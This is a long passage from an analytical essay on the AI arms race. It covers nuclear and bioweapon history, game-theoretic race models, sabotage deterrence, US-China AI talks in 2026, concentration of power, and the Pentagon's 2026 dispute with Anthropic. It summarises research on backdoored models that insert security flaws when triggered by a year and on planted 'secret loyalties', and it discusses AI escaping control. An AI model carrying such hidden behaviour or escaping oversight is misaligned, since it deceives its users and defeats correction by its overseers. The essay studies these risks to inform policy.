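The discovery did not stop the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that it had built more than it needed because it had prepared for a possible Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union, far behind, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. The race that Americans had imagined in 1958 then became real, as the Soviet Union built enough long-range missiles to overtake the United States by about 1970.

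Governments also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A government therefore cannot assume that a rival is doing nothing. But it can find out what the rival is doing before it commits itself, and secrecy makes that harder, as Rotblat's silence did at Los Alamos.

### The Baruch Plan

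In June 1945, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. They correctly predicted that the United States would not keep its monopoly on the bomb, because other countries knew the basic physics and could overcome the American head start in three or four years. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island first. Four physicists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

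The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, so the forecast was accurate. It is much less certain that a demonstration would have prevented the race. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies and would have wanted a bomb anyway.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority could inspect any country, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

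The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while only the Americans had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

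In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. On 30 December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Historians still disagree about whether any American offer could have succeeded. The episode at least suggests that a country with a monopoly will struggle to negotiate an agreement, because its rival has a strong reason to catch up before agreeing to anything. Aschenbrenner's hope of winning first and negotiating afterwards faces the same difficulty.

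### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The history of biological weapons is strong evidence against the idea that restraint by one side will lead to restraint by the other. People who blame arms races on mutual suspicion often conclude that it will.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soon after signing, Soviet leaders secretly created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed germs for war, including antibiotic-resistant anthrax and plague. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and became the largest biological weapons programme in history. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from the programme's military part.

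One explanation is that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing. If so, this was another race against a programme that did not exist. But Soviet scientists also had their own reasons to want a weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded Brezhnev that the new methods of genetics would produce better weapons, and money for Soviet biology followed.

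On either explanation, the treaty's main weakness was that it provided no inspections. The United States therefore could not prove that it had stopped, and the Soviet Union could continue in secret with little risk of exposure. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Nixon's decision still did little to weaken the United States, because it could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A country that stopped its AI research while others continued might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

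### How much danger does a racing programme accept?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that the reaction could not spread in this way.

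Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger, the loss was always greater, though at extreme temperatures it was only about 1.6 times the gain. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures, and another effect would have cooled the air further. LA-602 called the reaction unlikely, but also called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking.

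A more famous figure, three in a million, is harder to trust. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory. By her account, he had decided in 1942 to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability, and said the reaction had been shown to be impossible. LA-602 gives a ratio of energies, not a probability.

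Compton's threshold has become a standard in the debate about AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang say they want governments to stay near it. They fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They date the conversation about the threshold to after Germany's defeat, when the pressure to race was gone. Buck dated it to 1942, when Compton thought he was racing Hitler, and quoted him as preferring Nazi slavery to a chance of ending humanity. If her account is right, at least one leader in a race refused to accept even a tiny chance of extinction.

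The project was less careful about smaller dangers. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Oppenheimer's team was under great pressure to test the bomb before the talks. They fired it on 16 July 1945, after a night of thunderstorms, without warning families living within 20 miles.

The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 shows how badly experts can misjudge a new weapon. The Soviet Union had tested an early thermonuclear bomb the previous August, and the United States wanted a hydrogen bomb small enough for an aircraft. Its designers predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual explosion was 15 megatons.

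The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When neutrons hit lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers assumed that lithium-7, the other 60% of the lithium, would do almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it too, which produced more tritium and therefore a larger explosion.

Forecasts in the hours before the test showed the wind becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. Radioactive ash fell on the people of Rongelap, who waited two days for evacuation, and on 23 Japanese fishermen outside the official danger zone. One of the fishermen died that September. Later in the month of the test, another bomb in the same series yielded 11 megatons, against an original prediction of 4.

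A slower programme might have made the same mistake about lithium-7, since nobody suspected it. But a programme in less of a hurry could have waited for better wind, cleared a wider area, or tried a smaller device first.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

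Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
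- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at s = µ/(en). No team can then do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is:

1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en

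Danger therefore depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. The table applies the model's formulas to a race between three American companies and one Chinese developer, with µ = 0.5 and e = 0.4, before and after the Americans merge into one project. It also covers two other versions of the model, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which each team knows everyone's.

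| Situation | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 4 | 0.4 | 69% | 82% | 75% |
| Merger, same enmity | 2 | 0.4 | 38% | 76% | 59% |
| Merger, enmity doubles | 2 | 0.8 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| Merger, highest enmity | 2 | 1.0 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages are illustrative, because nobody can measure µ or e, but the pattern is more useful. A merger that doesn't change enmity reduces the risk, and reduces it greatly when nobody knows anyone's capability. If the merger doubles enmity, the benefit disappears or nearly disappears, and the risk is higher than before when everyone knows everyone's capability.

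Merging the American companies could raise the average enmity between teams even if nobody's feelings changed. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but American companies probably mind losing to one another less than losing to China. A merger would therefore remove the milder rivalries and leave the most hostile one.

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team that knows it is weak can see that it will win only by taking risks. When everyone knows everything, the leader takes just enough risk to keep the second team from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so a narrow lead is dangerous and a lead as large as e allows complete safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins. Openness can reduce the danger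 in that model when rivals learn that they are far apart.

This gives some support to Aschenbrenner, who wants a large American lead so that developers can be careful without falling behind. But the model leaves out theft, sabotage and war, which a rival might use against a leader it could not catch. It also doesn't show whether merging the companies would widen the lead.

### Would one American project widen the lead?

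Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the companies' chips would speed up American development by about a year. Forethought sees several ways the United States could lose that gain. China might merge its own developers, and might do so faster. A large government project would be more bureaucratic, and with fewer competing teams it might have fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow American development, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

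A wider lead might not make a country more cautious. If Congress paid for a project to beat China, the project's leaders would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. The United States kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union.

Competition between American companies has some benefits that a merger would remove. Companies examine one another's models for faults and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors. Regulation could limit the worst effects of their rivalry without a merger. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race between the United States and China. That guess could be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond, or if the American merger goes unusually smoothly.

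The guess depends on China having room to speed up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it does, because they see little sign that its government is now racing to superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people and companies connected with the United States. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. But Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could lead China to join one.

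The comparison with the missile gap has limits. Germany in 1942 was nowhere near an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union in 1958 had almost no intercontinental missiles. Chinese companies, however, are within about a year of the leading American AI companies, so the United States has a real competitor even if the Chinese state is not rushing. American pressure may be strengthening that competitor. Before the leaders' summit in September 2026, Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said that more American restrictions would only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient.

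### The Manhattan trap

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that they make racing extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their survival. They might attack the project's data centres before it finished, perhaps with conventional weapons or cyberattacks in the hope of keeping the war small. Good security would stop spies from stealing the project's work and erasing its lead, but it would also give rivals a stronger reason to attack.

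Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size needs vast amounts of power and many chips, which satellites and spies can find. Or China might not attack because it expects to win, but then the race would be very close, and the Americans would have no lead to give them time for safety work.

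The race also makes loss of control more likely. An AI system could give a state a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even in the winning state, the few people in charge of the AI might be able to overthrow the government.

People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma fits better. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. They illustrate it with these values for one country:

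| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers, a country needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

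The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2 here. A president who thought winning would be almost as good as mutual restraint might set it at 9, and would then need to be more than 50% sure that the rival would hold back. If the value rose above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and trust would not help. Katzke and Futerman's main disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about this value. He thinks a careful winner could make the world safe, while they think a winner would probably face war, loss of control or dictatorship.

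A rational government could take a terrible risk. Suppose American officials think their own AI has a 10% chance of escaping control and causing extinction, but that if they stop, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and become dominant. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build theirs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

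### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to restrain an arms race more than trust would. They reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because they think China would act against it before it succeeded. Satellites could easily find a guarded compound in the desert, and many of the best researchers the project would need are Chinese citizens.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a situation called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy, in which rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They could begin by spying, then bribe insiders or hack the training run so that the model performed badly. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Burying the data centre would offer limited protection, because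 construction would take three to five times as long and spies and hackers could still get in.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments keep the standoff stable by saying in advance what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is cheating. It compares this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that neither could attack without fearing retaliation.

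The history of attacks on nuclear programmes is less encouraging. American officials seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq greatly expanded its nuclear effort and hid it better. Such sabotage may come too late or persuade the victim to try harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that China and the United States also have nuclear weapons, so each would hesitate to attack the other over research that might look harmless. But they add that President Kennedy risked nuclear war in 1962 over a shift in the balance of power.

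Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, points out that if developers learned to resist hacking and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. The need to protect model weights from foreign governments is one of the best arguments for state involvement, but that protection could remove the least violent ways of stopping a reckless project.

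*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares four possible futures. Its categories closely match the four routes to catastrophe.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting seizure of power or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt to dangerous AI development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
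| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by researchers who strongly favour a halt. In rating light regulation, they also assume that companies will publish very capable models for anyone to use, which a licensing system could prevent. The comparison is still useful because it rates each risk separately. In Barnett and Scher's view, moving from lightly regulated companies to a national project greatly reduces misuse, increases the risks of war and harmful lock-in, and leaves the risk of losing control high.

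### The talks of autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the talks would help Washington understand China's advances, risks and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That could help prevent another missile gap by showing whether a rival is racing at all.

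Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements were nearly identical, except that the American one referred to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one referred to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The visit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

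US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

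On 20 November Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither side had explained how this would work, and Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

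The incident channel is probably the most valuable result. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A similar link could let one government warn the other that a model had escaped, or explain that a cyberattack was an accident. But none of these agreements limits what either country may build.

### Can only states end a race?

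People outside government have sometimes stopped dangerous work on their own. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different species. The pause appears to have held until a conference in California drew up safety rules in February 1975. In the same years, Biopreparat was recruiting scientists to use the new genetics for weapons. A voluntary pause could not bind a secret government programme, and only another government could demand the right to inspect one.

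Arms treaties have worked best where each side could check the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their long-range missile launchers because satellites could count them. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of shorter-range missiles and to let each other's inspectors visit their bases. They destroyed 2,692 missiles under that treaty. The United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have a point when they call an AI moratorium without verification toothless, especially because armed forces want some of the abilities it would ban.

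Arms control inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but governments refuse inspections that would expose their other military secrets. It is easiest to satisfy both when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and few other industries use it. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions, because training it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see and that are separate from everyday uses of AI.

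Hopes of verifying a treaty on superintelligence are probably too optimistic. The companies trying to build superintelligence also sell their newest models to the public, and they use similar chips for both. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what is running inside it. Verification may also get harder, because better algorithms could eventually let developers build dangerous systems with far fewer chips. A treaty would need inspectors with access to the machines or their records, and it would be easier to enforce while training still requires large sites.

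A national project might make such a treaty simpler in one respect, since a government could open a single project to inspectors and order it to stop. But large state programmes also give people a stake in continuing them, as Biopreparat did. And a government can accept limits on an industry it does not own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants. By 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Russia's nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018 showed that a signatory could still cheat.

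Rivals can cooperate in some ways without a treaty. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority. A company could likewise share safety methods with Chinese developers, unless its government had classified them.

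## Would government control put too much power in too few hands?

A national AI project could prevent accidents, keep spies away from its model weights and stay ahead of China, and still leave the country with a dictator. Success could make that more likely, because the people in charge would control a technology that nobody else could match. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this risk their main objection to a merger in a Forethought research note released in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They could not tell whether a merger would help prevent theft or help in the race against China, but they were more confident that it would concentrate power, so their best guess was that it would do more harm than good. They called this guess very uncertain, but thought nobody should be confident of the opposite.

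### How a merger would concentrate power

Very few people can tell whether an AI developer is abusing its technology, and many of them work for competing developers. Those competitors have a motive to look for abuse, because exposing it could win them customers. If the companies were merged into one project, most of these experts would have the same employer, and that project would have all the chips and money that the companies now divide between them.

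Competition also gives the public access to strong AI. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose customers to one that sold a slightly weaker model. A government project would have much less reason to sell, so its staff could end up with far better systems than the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that are supposed to watch it. Access can narrow even when companies remain separate, as it did when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the restriction to end.

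Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a president has limited time and could oversee one project much more closely than six companies. But the project and the government would be less able to restrain each other, because the project would gain access to the state's other resources and its leaders would probably owe their jobs to the president.

The hardest danger to detect is what Hadshar and Davidson call a secret loyalty. Someone inside the project could train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone, and both the army and the tax office might then adopt it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that developers can hide behaviour in a model. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Rival developers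 might find a hidden loyalty by testing one another's models, and they could at least offer buyers an alternative.

### Why promised checks may fail

A government could write rules against all of this. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell them to the public, and forbid the project from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would help but protect the public less well than competitors do. A company that stops selling good products loses money whatever its chief executive wants, whereas a rule works only if someone enforces it. They had seen no convincing plan for making a project obey once it was more powerful than the people enforcing the rules.

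One check on American use of the atomic bomb was a British veto, which did not last. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Britain agreed to its use against Japan in July 1945. After the war, members of Congress learned of the veto and objected strongly. Britain still had no bomb and wanted American information, so it gave up the veto in January 1948. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar pact for AI, partly because allies could provide a check on how the United States used it. The British case suggests that they could do so only while the United States still needed something from them.

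### The chain of command

Aschenbrenner shares this fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the American government without employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work. He would therefore put superintelligence under institutions with long experience of restraining people who have overwhelming force. The American military could already seize power, but the constitution, the courts and generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders have kept it in check for more than two centuries. The country relies on such restraints, rather than on companies with their own nuclear weapons, to prevent the government from abusing its power.

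By contrast, he says, the special arrangements for governing AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. At OpenAI, for example, a non-profit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, Dario Amodei confirmed in June 2026 that Anthropic's governance system could remove him as chief executive. OpenAI's board had the same power, but its dismissal of Altman did not last.

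Aschenbrenner is right that government institutions have a much better record than company boards. But his point about automation also applies to government. If AI could carry out a chief executive's coup without employees, it could do the same for a president without soldiers. The country would then depend on how the project had trained its AI, and on who had chosen that training, rather than on generals refusing illegal orders. An AI might refuse such orders more reliably than a frightened young officer would, but only if the people training it wanted that. Courts and Congress would still exist, but both rely on other people to carry out their decisions.

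### Who can order a nuclear strike?

Nuclear weapons are the closest existing test of Aschenbrenner's argument, and American control of them is less reassuring than he suggests. The president alone can order a launch, from anywhere in the world, without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the cabinet. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares this power with that of AI chief executives such as Altman and Amodei, who can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm would be less direct, because other people would have to misuse the models first. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful mainly as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

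Presidential control of American nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. The system makes it hard for a reckless general to launch an attack, but does little to restrain a reckless president. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order to launch, but when asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly.

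Officials have therefore improvised precautions. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1974, later said that he had told commanders to check with him before obeying any unusual order from President Nixon, who was close to resigning. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, reminded staff to involve him if an order to launch arrived, although he had no legal power to stop one. These precautions depended on people in the chain of command who were willing to hesitate, and an automated chain might have no such people.

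According to Gibbons, members of Congress have proposed a law to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable with the president having sole authority over their use, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The United States has kept sole authority anyway. No president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but by the rule of three, 81 years without a strike cannot by themselves rule out a yearly risk of about 1 in 27. The record is also a poor guide to the risk of a coup, because nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing a country, whereas AI could read citizens' messages and run a police force.

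### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 an AI company and the American government fought openly over who should decide how the military uses AI. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

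In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Recent history gives some support to his second point. From 2006 a secret court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. For most of that time, officials could have sincerely told a supplier that the surveillance was lawful.

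On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Hegseth said he would otherwise either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

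Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic a hostile party in a memorandum, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

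### Could the government have forced Anthropic to comply?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether it would have worked. The act lets the president require a company to accept a contract and to put government orders first. It also lets him allocate the company's services on conditions he considers necessary for national defence. US administrations have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

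The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers whether the government could have demanded the same model without the two contractual restrictions. Officials would say this was an existing product on different terms, and Anthropic would say it sold no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government.

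The government could instead have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. That looks much more like making a company build something new, which the act does not clearly permit. It might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts treat training decisions as a kind of editing.

This uncertainty matters for Hadshar and Davidson's argument because they value separate companies partly for their ability to resist the government. If the president can legally take a company's AI on his own terms, its ability to resist is much weaker. Rozenshtein points out that a threat can also change a company's behaviour without reaching a court.

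### The courts disagree

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the president and Hegseth had illegally punished the company for criticising them. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found that it had no good reason for penalties this broad.

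She also found that Hegseth had ignored safeguards written into the law. Congress had allowed him to exclude a supplier in this way only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and the government's records did not show which alternatives the department had considered. Hadshar and Davidson worry about this kind of failure, in which an official does not follow a rule meant to restrain him.

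A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. It held by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges in the eventual majority had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, while the third, Karen Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

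The rulings concern different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but don't let it ban its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. They still disagree about whether the government broke the Constitution.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Samuel Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.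 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### What each side takes from the dispute

Supporters of the Pentagon see a company trying to overrule elected officials. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The best example is Michael's testimony that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to phone them each time it wanted an exception to either restriction. An officer who had to wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack would face something close to the private veto that Aschenbrenner fears. But the Pentagon could have avoided this by buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

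Critics of the Pentagon think the government is punishing Anthropic for objecting to mass surveillance. They could also argue that the public learned of the dispute only because Anthropic was independent. If its researchers had worked for a classified government project, they could have objected to their superiors, but describing the dispute to a newspaper might have been a crime. But Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

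Competition prevents any one AI company from dictating terms to the government, but the dispute shows that it also lets the government replace a company that objects. By February, according to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, however, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

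A judge ruled against the president, which fits Aschenbrenner's argument. But federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's order, and Lin's final ruling took six months. Aschenbrenner expects AI to make a decade's progress in a year during the intelligence explosion. At that rate, it would make five years' progress in six months, and courts working at their present speed would be judging how officials had used systems that were already obsolete.

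### Amodei on private control

In June 2026, an interviewer asked Amodei why the government should not take over his company, Anthropic. He replied that governments had helped to build almost every earlier major technology, and that he would not have chosen to leave AI mainly to the private sector. That month he also proposed a narrow government power to block unsafe releases (Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). In September he again said that private control made him uncomfortable, but he preferred joint governance to control by the government alone (Bolt's *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, 2026).

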